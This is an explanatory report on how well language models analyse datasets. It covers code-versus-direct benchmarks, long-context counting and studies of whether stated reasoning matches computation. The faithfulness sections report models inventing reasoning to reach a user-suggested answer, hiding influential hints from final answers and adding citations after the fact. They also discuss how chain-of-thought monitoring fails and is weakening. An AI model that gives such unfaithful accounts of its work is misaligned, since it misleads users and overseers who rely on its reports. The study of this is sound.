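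Splitting an analysis into stages creates places to check for errors, but the hand-offs between stages can also fail. *Less Is More* (2026) reports on chatbots that answer questions about program code. With one model, an agent that called tools over several steps answered 25.0% of questions correctly, while a simpler design answered 58.3% correctly. Sometimes a tool returned the correct result, but the agent misread it when writing the final answer.

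Dividing the four-step analysis into four stages adds three hand-offs, for seven steps in all. If each hand-off also fails 5% of the time and d, the chance of catching each error, stays at 0.2, the chance of accepting a wrong analysis rises from 14.6% to 23.4%. If making the stages visible raises d to 0.8, that chance falls to 5.3%. Dividing the analysis reduces the risk only if a person or program checks the intermediate results.

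*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when comparing single agents with teams under the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. By the paper's measure, teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that checked the work. Coordinated teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial reasoning that divides into separate parts, but every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks, where each step constrains the next.

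## Experiments on whether stated reasoning matches the computation

A manager who doubts the answer "South" can ask the model to show its work. The model responds by generating more text, whereas a human analyst would reopen the spreadsheet. It matters a lot whether the model writes its explanation before or after the answer.

When the explanation comes after the answer, the model writes text that fits the table, the question and its own reply. The calculation is over by then, and although some of the internal activity from earlier tokens is still available, the explanation need not draw on it. An explanation written before the answer, usually called a chain of thought, becomes part of the input for the answer and so can affect it. But the model may already have arrived at "South" internally, in which case the written steps did not produce that answer.

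Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why a model's explanations might not be faithful. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, which describe steps such as carrying the one, but it has to learn to do arithmetic internally without such a guide.

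### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) directly compared stated reasoning with computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of that model. Its units, called features, often respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed which features influenced which others in producing the output. They then tested such graphs by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

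For 36 + 59, the graph had two paths running in parallel:

1. One path estimated the rough size of the sum. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 fed into a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 fed into a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model answered 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got there, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This explanation is roughly correct for the last digit, but it describes a carry where the graph shows a rough estimate.

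The last-digit feature is also active in tables. In one sample text, it was active where a column of monthly costs rises from $26,880 to $35,820, which is roughly adding 9 to 26 in thousands. In another, it helped the model predict the year 1995 in a journal citation. Replacing it with the feature that handles two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, so the feature affects the output.

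Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture of the model's computation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Tracing the graph took Anthropic a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words, so the method is impractical for checking a quarterly revenue analysis. Separate research at MIT is consistent with the Claude result. According to a summary by IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, language models represent numbers as helices and add them differently from both people and calculators. But that research did not re-test the Claude result, and newer models may add differently.

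The mismatch is harmless for a single sum, because carrying the one is a valid way to get 95 and anyone can check it, whatever the model did internally. But "I removed the trial accounts" is a claim about what happened, and it helps the manager only if it is true.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also examined reasoning that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote before answering. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. The model could not compute the cosine of 23,423. Its written steps mentioned using a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

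In a third prompt, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4. After finding the cosine, the model would have to multiply it by 5. The graph showed that the model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then wrote that down as the cosine. The true value, in radians, is about 0.76, so 0.8 looks reasonable. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written steps to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested.

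This example was artificial, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. But managers often say what answer they expect. Suppose the manager writes, "Finance thinks it's North, can you confirm?" The answer would be North if the model left in the inactive customer F or compared totals, and a model working backwards from "North" could present either calculation with a plausible reason.

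### Planted hints

Tracing features is too slow for a large survey, so most researchers use a faster test. They add something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the addition.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download and that developers have trained to write long chains of thought. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from two standard tests, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. The procedure was:

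1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the three wrong options at random as the target, and ask again with a hint pointing to it.
3. Count the hint as having influenced the model if the answer changed and the new answer is the target.
4. For those cases only, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Step 3 counts every switch to the target, so it may include a few answers that would have changed with any rewording of the prompt.

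Hints changed the answer to the target in an average of 20.2% to 44.6% of runs, depending on the model. The faithfulness rate was 69.7% across the 10,276 influenced answers in the main analysis. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and Young found that a model's size barely predicted its rate. The rate also varied greatly with the type of hint.

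| What the hint claimed | Rate according to one AI judge | Rate according to keywords plus three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt give this option as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
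| Someone obtained this option through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two columns are based on the same answers, but they differ by more than 43 percentage points for the professor hint. The keyword method counts any mention of the professor, while the single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The 69.7% is a rough figure because it is hard to say which verdict is right when a chain of thought notes the professor's opinion and then argues for the same option on scientific grounds.

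Someone who reads only the final answer often sees less than the judges did. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a manager who reads only the final answer is unlikely to learn that the hint mattered.

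Young's design follows a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared reasoning models with seven ordinary chat models and found that the chat models rarely mentioned the hints. The reasoning models mentioned them more often overall, but their rates varied widely between types of hint.

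Young also describes a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Spreadsheets often contain helpful hints, such as summary rows. A model might copy a figure from a summary row while describing how it averaged the column. If the row were out of date, the answer would be wrong and the description would not explain why.

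### Citations added afterwards

Some systems cite passages in the source documents to support their answers. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a citation can be unfaithful, meaning the model did not rely on the passage, even when the passage supports the statement. The model may write from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that agrees. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

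*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested whether training a model to search for correct answers stops it from adding citations after the fact. It compared three trained search agents with their untrained counterparts on four datasets. The rate of citations added after the fact changed by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. Only one of the 12 changes was statistically significant, and it was an increase. The training rewarded correct answers, so it did not penalize an agent for citing a passage it had not used.

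A correct citation still helps someone check a single figure, even if the model got the figure from somewhere else. But a citation to the whole revenue column does not show which rows went into an average. A model that has memorized last year's figure may also repeat it after the data change and cite the new table.

### When the answer depends on the written steps

The strongest argument for reading a model's reasoning comes from problems the model cannot solve without writing. A model can do only so much calculation per token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, using the text as memory. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, models that reasoned at length did far better than models that answered directly, so the written steps almost certainly helped produce the answers.

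In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on their stated reasoning. They cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answers changed. If an answer stays the same when steps are removed, it probably did not depend on them. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* reports that the reasoning was more faithful when the tasks were harder or the models were smaller.

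Even unfaithful reasoning can be informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, supports reading chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, while accepting that some of it will be missed. Much the same applies to data analysis. The manager has good reason to suspect a mistake if the written steps add G's revenue to the northern total, but steps that describe leaving G out are weaker evidence that the model did so.

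However, the argument from necessity does not always hold. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) intervened on the reasoning of four Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models and found failures at three levels of necessity. On a large customer table, for example, a model might need to write out its sums but not its decision to keep the trial accounts. A reader would then see the arithmetic the model actually did, but not the decision that made the result wrong.

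Newer models also need the written steps less. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening, and that late-2026 models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction in the first stage of training and to some changes in model architecture. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

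Developers may be able to counteract some of this by training models to retain more information about their output in the chain of thought. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), this training substantially restored reasoning that earlier training had made less informative. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three safety benchmarks, but the benchmarks did not measure whether a model accurately reports its filters.

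### From quiz questions to datasets

Few of these experiments involve datasets, and their rates cannot be applied to data analysis. A planted hint is text that the model could mention, but a model that overlooks customer D may have nothing to mention, because the omission played no part in its written reasoning. The experiments show that an explanation can leave out something that decided the answer. They do not show how often a model says it excluded trial accounts when it included them.

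*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that reason in text with models that reason in internal numerical states. Monitors' success at detecting reliance on a hint depended less on this difference than on access to the model's internals and on the task, including whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning behind it. For the customer table, the answer hardly constrains the reasoning, since four of the six computations considered earlier give "South".

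A tester could adapt the hint design to data by changing a record that should not matter. Suppose they raise the revenue of trial account G from 10 to 1,000. The correct averages stay at 100 and 120. But if the model includes G, the North's average becomes (120 + 80 + 100 + 1,000) / 4 = 325, and the answer switches to North. A consistent switch over repeated runs would be strong evidence that G affects the answer, even if every explanation describes removing the trial accounts.

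Young describes a more direct method, by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into a program and running the program produces the answer. The program is a faithful account of the calculation because it is what produced the answer, but the method does not extend to open-ended reasoning that can't be expressed as code. The program also can't confirm the model's stated reasons for choosing a calculation, such as using the mean instead of the median because revenues were evenly spread.

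## Benchmarks comparing direct answers with computed ones

A program leaves a record of the calculation and can also make the answer more accurate. The gain in accuracy depends largely on the amount of data. Researchers measure this gain by giving the same models the same questions with and without a code interpreter.

### Why exact sums are hard for a text generator

People add columns from right to left so that they can carry, but an LLM writes its answer from left to right. Suppose two regions have revenues of 4,568 and 3,431. No column reaches 10, and the total is 7,999. If the second region earns one unit more, the last column reaches 10, the carry runs through all the others, and the total becomes 8,000. A model that writes the total straight away has to write the first digit, 7 or 8, before any of the rest.

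In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add pairs of numbers, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without code, every model became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made some mistakes at 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake explained 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's. In one, the model carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. In the other, it misaligned the numbers, for example by adding 800 to 120 instead of 80. GPT-5 processes long numbers in groups of three digits, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

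A question about a dataset also requires the model to find every relevant value and keep track of it. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) tested a model on counting events in a record that was fully visible in its prompt. All of its answers were correct when there were about 14 events, but only 80% were correct when there were about 53. *TableRoute* (2026) found a similar decline in GPT-4o-mini and two other older models, whose average accuracy fell from 76.3% on short tables to 63.9% on long ones. Accuracy fell most on questions that required combining or calculating values, and less on questions that required looking them up.

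Writing out intermediate steps helps models calculate accurately. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right without written steps, but even frontier models need the steps for five-digit ones. But more data requires more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake.

A program does not get longer as the table grows. In Python, the manager's question about average revenue takes one line, where `t` is the customer table:

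```python
t[(t.status == "active") & (t.account == "paying")].groupby("region").revenue.mean()
```

The same line of code works for seven customers or seven million. The model only has to write it correctly and copy the result into its answer. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it still made a few mistakes because it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

A model can do a long exact calculation if it works in small enough steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a fairly small model that computed an MD5 digest, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. At 99% accuracy per step, it would have had about a 14% chance of finishing correctly. The procedure also worked when a second LLM replaced the tools and did the arithmetic. But someone had specified the small steps in advance, which people don't usually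 do when they paste a table into a chatbot.

### The same models with and without Python

Jin and colleagues tested five models both ways on four benchmarks:

- TableBench has about 700 questions, each about one small table. They involve checking facts, numerical reasoning or data analysis, and have short answers.
- DABench has 257 questions, each about one CSV file, a spreadsheet saved as plain text. A typical question asks for a statistic after filtering the rows, or compares groups.
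- DSBench has 466 tasks that require combining several tables, often with hundreds of columns and tens of thousands of rows.
- DAB-Step Research asks for 100 open-ended reports on payments data and the accompanying documents.

When answering directly, the models received the files as text. With Python, they could run code up to 30 times and see up to 1,200 characters of output each time. An LLM judge marked the short answers as right or wrong and scored the reports from 0 to 5 for content and for format. Each cell in the table below gives the score for direct answering, then the score with Python.

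| Model | DABench (%) | DSBench (%) | TableBench (%) | Report content (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.46 → 80.93 | 14.72 → 44.48 | 66.63 → 67.70 | 4.61 → 3.26 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32.30 → 86.77 | 25.77 → 44.79 | 72.61 → 62.52 | 4.80 → 4.55 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 36.58 → 89.49 | 30.67 → 53.07 | 74.04 → 74.40 | 4.68 → 3.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.57 → 84.82 | 29.75 → 56.44 | 69.98 → 67.34 | 4.65 → 3.81 |
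| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.46 → 83.66 | 26.69 → 47.24 | 69.38 → 63.52 | 4.49 → 3.09 |

Using Python raised scores by 53 to 62 percentage points on DABench and by 19 to 30 on DSBench. On DABench, it made far more difference than the choice of model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Jin and colleagues tested only with Python, scored 80.54, more than twice Claude 4.5 Opus's score without Python.

These gaps could reflect missing data as well as calculation errors, because the direct prompts included at most 20,000 characters per file and 60,000 in total. A file with 50 characters per row reaches the per-file limit after 400 rows, so a model answering directly might never have received the rows it needed. The prompt told models to say what they could answer from the visible part and not to invent the rest, but a model that correctly reported missing rows would presumably still have been marked wrong.

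### Small tables

On TableBench, the advantage of using code nearly disappeared, and three of the five models did better without Python. The benefit of code therefore seems to depend on the amount of data and calculation. An interpreter adds little when the table fits in the prompt and the question needs only a few values.

A model that runs code can also make mistakes in loading the file, working out what the columns contain or interpreting output that may be cut short. Such mistakes may explain why GPT-5.2 scored 10 points lower with Python on TableBench's fact-checking questions, many of which need little calculation, but slightly higher on the numerical and analytical ones. They explain Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results less easily, since that model did worse with Python on all three kinds of question, and its score on the numerical ones fell from 85.39 to 72.07.

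A manager with seven customers therefore probably loses little accuracy by asking for a direct answer. But someone who tries a chatbot on a small extract and finds that its answers are right might then paste in the whole customer file, where direct answers are much less accurate.

### The same complete table

In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave the models the complete table in both conditions, which removed the problem of missing data. They used 154 questions from RADAR-T, a benchmark that deliberately adds flaws such as missing values and outliers to real tables. Typical questions ask for the mean age gap between film couples or the number of online courses rated above 4.1. For one part of the experiment, human reviewers produced clean tables by repairing the flaws that affected the answers.

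| Model | Repaired tables, direct | Repaired tables, with code | Original tables, direct | Original tables, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 29.2% | 98.1% | 16.2% | 46.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 67.5% | 92.9% | 35.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.0% | 97.4% | 18.8% | 47.4% |

On the repaired tables, a model answering directly had all the data it needed and no relevant errors, but code still improved accuracy by 25 to 69 points. This is the clearest evidence that calculating over many values is in itself hard for the models. The comparison isn't quite even, because the models with code could use up to five responses, which gave them some chance to correct themselves. The three models are also weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

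On the original tables, MiniMax-M2.5 did better without code. An interpreter calculates an average exactly even when a revenue figure is mistyped, so its exactness is of limited use if nobody notices the error.

### AI judges preferred the direct reports

In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, direct answering clearly did better only on the research reports. The judge gave all five models higher content scores when they answered directly. GPT-5.2's content score was 4.61 without Python and 3.26 with it, and its format score fell from 4.81 to 3.42.

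Jin and colleagues think the difference arises because the LLM judge prefers flowing prose and penalises the more structured text that agents produce. Such a preference would be expected to affect the format score, but if they are right, it also affected the content score, which was supposed to measure only whether a report was correct and complete. The direct reports may also have been more complete in ways that deserved credit. Rewriting both sets of reports in the same style and scoring them again would help separate the two explanations.

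The direct reports probably did not have better evidence. One task came with a file of 138,236 payments, but direct prompts could include only 20,000 characters per file. At 100 characters per payment, the model would have seen about 200 payments. It could have written a fluent paragraph about payment disputes, but it could not have calculated the share of disputed payments across the whole file. A Python agent could calculate that share exactly, and Jin and colleagues report that their agent got 7.79%.

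A judge who only reads the two reports cannot directly see this difference. Both may contain plausible percentages, and the better-written one may seem better researched. A second judge does not necessarily help. Jin and colleagues compared two LLM judges' scores on 50 reports and found that the differences centred near zero, but two models can agree because they both prefer well-written prose. A judge would have to recalculate at least some of the figures to assess the content.

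These judges were LLMs, so the result does not establish that people would make the same mistake. It is a reason to be less confident in benchmarks that use LLMs to grade open-ended analysis, since a model could score well by writing better without analysing more of the data.

### A test on census questions

Mathematica, an American policy research company, tested models on the kind of analysis that governments use for funding decisions. In *Trusting your LLM*, Dotter and Shao (2026) wrote 35 questions about the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Some questions were descriptive, such as estimates for a whole population, and others were about cause and effect.

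The descriptive questions require survey weights. If one respondent represents 80 people and another represents 200, an analyst who counts each of them once will get the wrong estimate for the population. A model therefore has to select the right records and weight them correctly.

In one condition the models could write and run Python on the survey data. In the other, which Dotter and Shao call "reasoning-only", they had neither code nor data. Dotter and Shao included this second condition mainly to check whether the models could reproduce the answers from training, since a model that has memorised a published census figure can appear to have calculated it. It does not test prompt-to-answer analysis, because the prompt contained no data.

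In an article also called *Trusting your LLM* (2026), Nigenda, Dotter and Burns say the errors in the reasoning-only answers were often large enough to change a decision maker's conclusions. With code, accuracy on the descriptive questions ranged from 75% to 92%, depending on the model. ChatGPT 5.1 with code answered all the cause-and-effect questions correctly, but not all the population estimate questions. Performance was worse when the data had unclear labels or poor documentation.

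The study is good evidence that a model's memory cannot replace survey data. It is weaker evidence of how well models would do with the relevant records in the prompt, which is closer to what an ordinary user would try.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

In plain arithmetic, the best models have nearly closed the gap between direct and computed answers. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems, which were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens but had no calculator. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right, and all their mistakes were on sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits, which are much longer than business figures.

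Bie and colleagues' results for 2025 models are not directly comparable, because their prompt asked for "just the answer". The improvement is still large, but it does not extend to every current model. Five open-weight models in Mohsenvand's test got only 149 to 199 problems right, mostly because they ran out of tokens on the long ones. Working out an exact answer in text can take thousands of words, while a program can compute it in one line.

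There is much less evidence on whether the newest models can answer questions about whole datasets directly, partly because benchmark designers have stopped asking them to. *SleuthBench* (2026) tests Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on tables with 1,000 rows, but gives them only a Python tool, without the table in the prompt. The stated reason is that LLMs are unreliable even at looking up cells, but this claim is based on research from 2024 and may no longer be true of the best models. *Argo-Bench* (2026) also tests Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra with tools, on company data.

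The most recent model with both scores available is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Zhang, Fan and colleagues tested with its written reasoning switched off. On all 313 RADAR-T questions, with the flaws left in, it scored 49.8% when answering directly and 59.7% with code. This gap of 10 points is much smaller than the 42 points for Qwen Plus on the same questions. The gap has probably shrunk for tables that fit comfortably in a prompt, but this is a guess based on one recent model and on flawed tables, which lower both scores. Better arithmetic cannot help with tables that don't fit, because the model never receives all the rows.

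Using code also appears to shift the difficulty from calculation to planning. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 27 points on *Argo-Bench* when its reasoning effort rose from the lowest setting to the highest. It had the same tools throughout, so the gain probably came from better decisions about what to compute. *Why Do Open-Source LLMs Struggle with Data Analysis?* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that planning quality was the main influence on a model's performance.

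### What accuracy scores leave out

Claude 4.5 Opus scored 74.04 on TableBench without Python and 74.40 with it. The scores are nearly equal, but only the Python answers come from code that a reader could check. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey of LLM data analysis systems, reports that most of them use code for precise calculation and direct answering for tasks such as combining results or writing them up.

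The method that is easier to check can be less accurate, as Python was for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on TableBench. These benchmarks do not measure how many of the mistakes a reviewer would find by reading the code.

The scores with and without Python also count correct answers that have invalid traces. A rise from 19.46% to 80.93% means many more answers matched the expected ones, but some of those matches could be luck, like answering "South" without excluding trial account G.

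Even a model with a very high score can make errors that its output doesn't reveal. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers in Mohsenvand's test were complete and had the same form as the correct ones, and the model had plenty of tokens left.

Mohsenvand gives a stronger assurance for Sketchpad, a very small model that does arithmetic one column at a time. At each step it reads only three cells, such as two digits and a carry, and writes the next digit. Because there are only 2,446 possible inputs, Mohsenvand could test them all and prove that the model's steps are exact for numbers of any length, provided that the ordinary software around it works correctly. The proof fails if the model can also read its earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. Mohsenvand proved that, for any finite set of tests, some model of this kind could pass them all and still make a mistake on a longer problem. Sketchpad's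 guarantee also covers only the arithmetic, so someone still has to decide whether G's revenue belongs in the sum.

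## Tests of whether the whole dataset was used

Even with exact arithmetic, the average is wrong if the model leaves a customer out of the sum, as it did with customer D. Several recent benchmarks test whether models can use every record in a long input. Most score only the final answer, so they can show that an answer is wrong but not which records the model missed.

### How records go missing

The input may exceed the model's context window, the limit on how many tokens it can take in at once, which was 272,000 for GPT-5. Software may then cut off whatever does not fit, or replace earlier parts with a summary (compaction). *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) points out that compaction assumes some early details can safely be forgotten. That assumption does not hold for a column of revenues, though it may for a long conversation.

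A retrieval program may pass on only some of the passages. It typically converts the question and each passage into a list of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. This works well for "What did customer D pay?". For an average over all customers, every qualifying row matters equally, so picking the most similar ones produces a non-random sample. The *DataMosaic* design by Zhang and colleagues also selects its data by similarity, mainly to save computation.

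The model may also receive every record but fail to use some of them. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that models can find relevant records but become less reliable at tasks such as counting distinct items as the input grows. It attributes this to the averaging inside the model. An average does not preserve the number of items averaged, since three ones and thirty ones both average one.

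A filter may match nothing. If the company's database stores "A" for active customers, a query for "active" returns no rows. The relevant data may also never have reached the system, for example if the southern office keeps its newest customers in a separate file.

| What went wrong | What a reader could notice in the answer | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Software cut or summarised the input | Usually nothing, unless the answer includes a warning or a row count | The row count of the original file |
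| Retrieval returned only some passages | Any citations show what it found, but not what it left out | A search through everything |
| The model overlooked some records | Usually nothing | Recalculating from all the records |
| A filter matched nothing | A suspicious zero or an empty list | Running the query without the filter |
| Nobody supplied the data | Nothing, unless the reader knows the business | A separate list of what should exist |

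The suspicious zero is the easiest sign to spot, but it appears only when the whole answer depends on the failed filter. If the filter fails for one region out of ten, the answer may compare only the other nine.

### Finding one record or using all of them

In a common long-input test, the "needle in a haystack", a tester hides a sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. RULER, an older benchmark, includes such tests, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes it as largely saturated for frontier models.

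A high score on this test is weak evidence that a model can count or average, because small error rates add up over many records. If a model has an independent 99% chance of picking up each relevant record, it will pick up all of 100 such records only 37% of the time. Missing a few typical records may hardly change an average, but it will make an exact count wrong.

The amount of work also grows differently. As Zhang, Kraska and Khattab explain, the needle stays the same size as the text gets longer. The work of counting grows in proportion to the number of records, and the work of comparing every pair grows with the square of that number.

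Jain and Velingker (2026) tested this difference directly in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*. They gave models lists of random words, each list about 128,000 tokens long, and asked for a run of consecutive words that met certain conditions. In one version the model had to find any matching run, and in another it had to find all matching runs. Each list contained exactly one matching run, so the correct answer was the same in both versions. In a separate pair of tasks, the model had to find either a run of five words in alphabetical order or the longest run in alphabetical order. The scores below are percentages at high reasoning effort.

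| Request | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any matching run | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| All matching runs | 99 | 93 | 59 |
| An alphabetical run of five words | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| The longest alphabetical run | 23 | 12 | 2 |

Opus 4.6 appeared to do better when it had to find all the runs, but only because its failures on the easier request were all refusals to answer. GPT-5.4's drop of two points over 100 lists is too small to mean much, so the evidence from the first pair of tasks comes mainly from Gemini and one weaker model. The second pair gives a clearer result, because every model that could find an alphabetical run did worse at finding the longest. However, the models could write only 16,000 tokens, and running out of tokens was the main cause of failure, so some of them might have succeeded with a higher limit.

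GPT-5.4 did better when it was allowed more output tokens. With 128,000, it found the alphabetical run in 92% of lists of about 26,000 words. But when Jain and Velingker used shorter words, fitting 60,000 into the same number of tokens, its score fell to 10%. A customer file could therefore fit easily into the context window and still have too many rows for the model to go through.

### Counting over long inputs

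*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of questions that depend on a large share of the input. In its synthetic half, OOLONG-synth, the prompt contains a long list of short texts, such as text messages, headlines or app reviews, each with a date and a user ID. The model has to sort the texts into categories, such as spam and not spam, and then answer a question about the list. The question might be how many texts are spam, which category one user's texts mostly fall into, or whether a category became more common after a given date.

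Bertsch and colleagues wanted each text to be easy to sort on its own, so they removed the texts that two fairly weak models both got wrong. The lists range from about 1,000 to 4 million tokens, and a list of 128,000 tokens can hold about 3,000 of the shortest texts. A numerical answer that is off by *n* scores 0.75ⁿ, so a count that is off by one scores 0.75 and one that is off by ten scores about 0.06. The table gives average scores out of 100.

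| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.94 | 81.94 | 62.42 |
| GPT-5 | 85.56 | 76.12 | 46.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.43 | 55.67 | 48.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.13 | 56.83 | 25.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.80 | 47.32 | 23.10 |

The decline occurred mostly because the models had trouble finding the relevant texts and adding them up. All of these inputs fit into the models' context windows, so truncation did not cause it. Sorting mistakes were not the main cause either, since the scores of four models rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points when Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to each text.

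These scores do not measure silent errors, because a model also loses points when it refuses or runs out of tokens. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, so it answered about 46% of all the questions wrongly. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, so it answered about 15% of all the questions wrongly. A user would therefore get fewer wrong answers from GPT-5.2, despite its lower benchmark score.

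The other half of the benchmark uses transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, for which fans had counted the dice rolls and spells by hand. Here Bertsch and colleagues also tested retrieval, using an agent running on GPT-5 that could search for relevant lines and run code for up to five steps. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 reading the whole transcript, as one would expect if the search missed some of the rolls.

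Newer models do better but still make many mistakes. In *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol scored 64% on 50 OOLONG-synth questions when it read the 128,000-token inputs directly. *Trained Agentic Context Management*, from October 2026, still says that frontier models have not saturated the benchmark. None of this research tested Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the best current models may well score higher.

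### Processing the input in pieces

Instead of reading a long input in one go, a model can write a program that works through it in pieces. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab call their version a recursive language model. It works like this:

1. Software stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only basic facts about it, such as its length and first few characters.
2. The model writes code that divides the input into pieces and calls a language model on each piece.
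3. The code stores the results and combines them.
4. The model sees a short extract of anything the code prints, and continues writing code until it sets a final answer.

An ordinary data agent can also loop over rows, but here the code inside the loop can call a language model, which matters when the records are text. On 50 OOLONG tasks with 131,000 tokens each, GPT-5 scored 44.0 when reading directly, 36.0 with code but no calls to another model, and 56.0 to 58.0 with those calls. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also ran Qwen3-Coder and saw it resort to keyword rules when its code could not call a model. Such a rule might count complaints by searching for "refund" and miss a customer who wrote "I want my money back". The manager's customer table does not have this problem, because region, status and account type are already columns.

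Recursive calls helped most on questions about pairs of records. With inputs of only 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the input directly and 58.0 to 76.0 when it used recursive calls.

Processing the data in pieces also leaves better evidence of coverage than a direct answer, because a reviewer can check in the code that the loop ran from the first row to the last. But this shows only that each piece went to a model, which may still have misread it. *Trained Agentic Context Management* found that mistakes in sorting the pieces and merging the results compound as the input gets longer. The model may also loop over only part of the data. On a document search task, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab saw models use their own expectations to narrow down which parts to examine.

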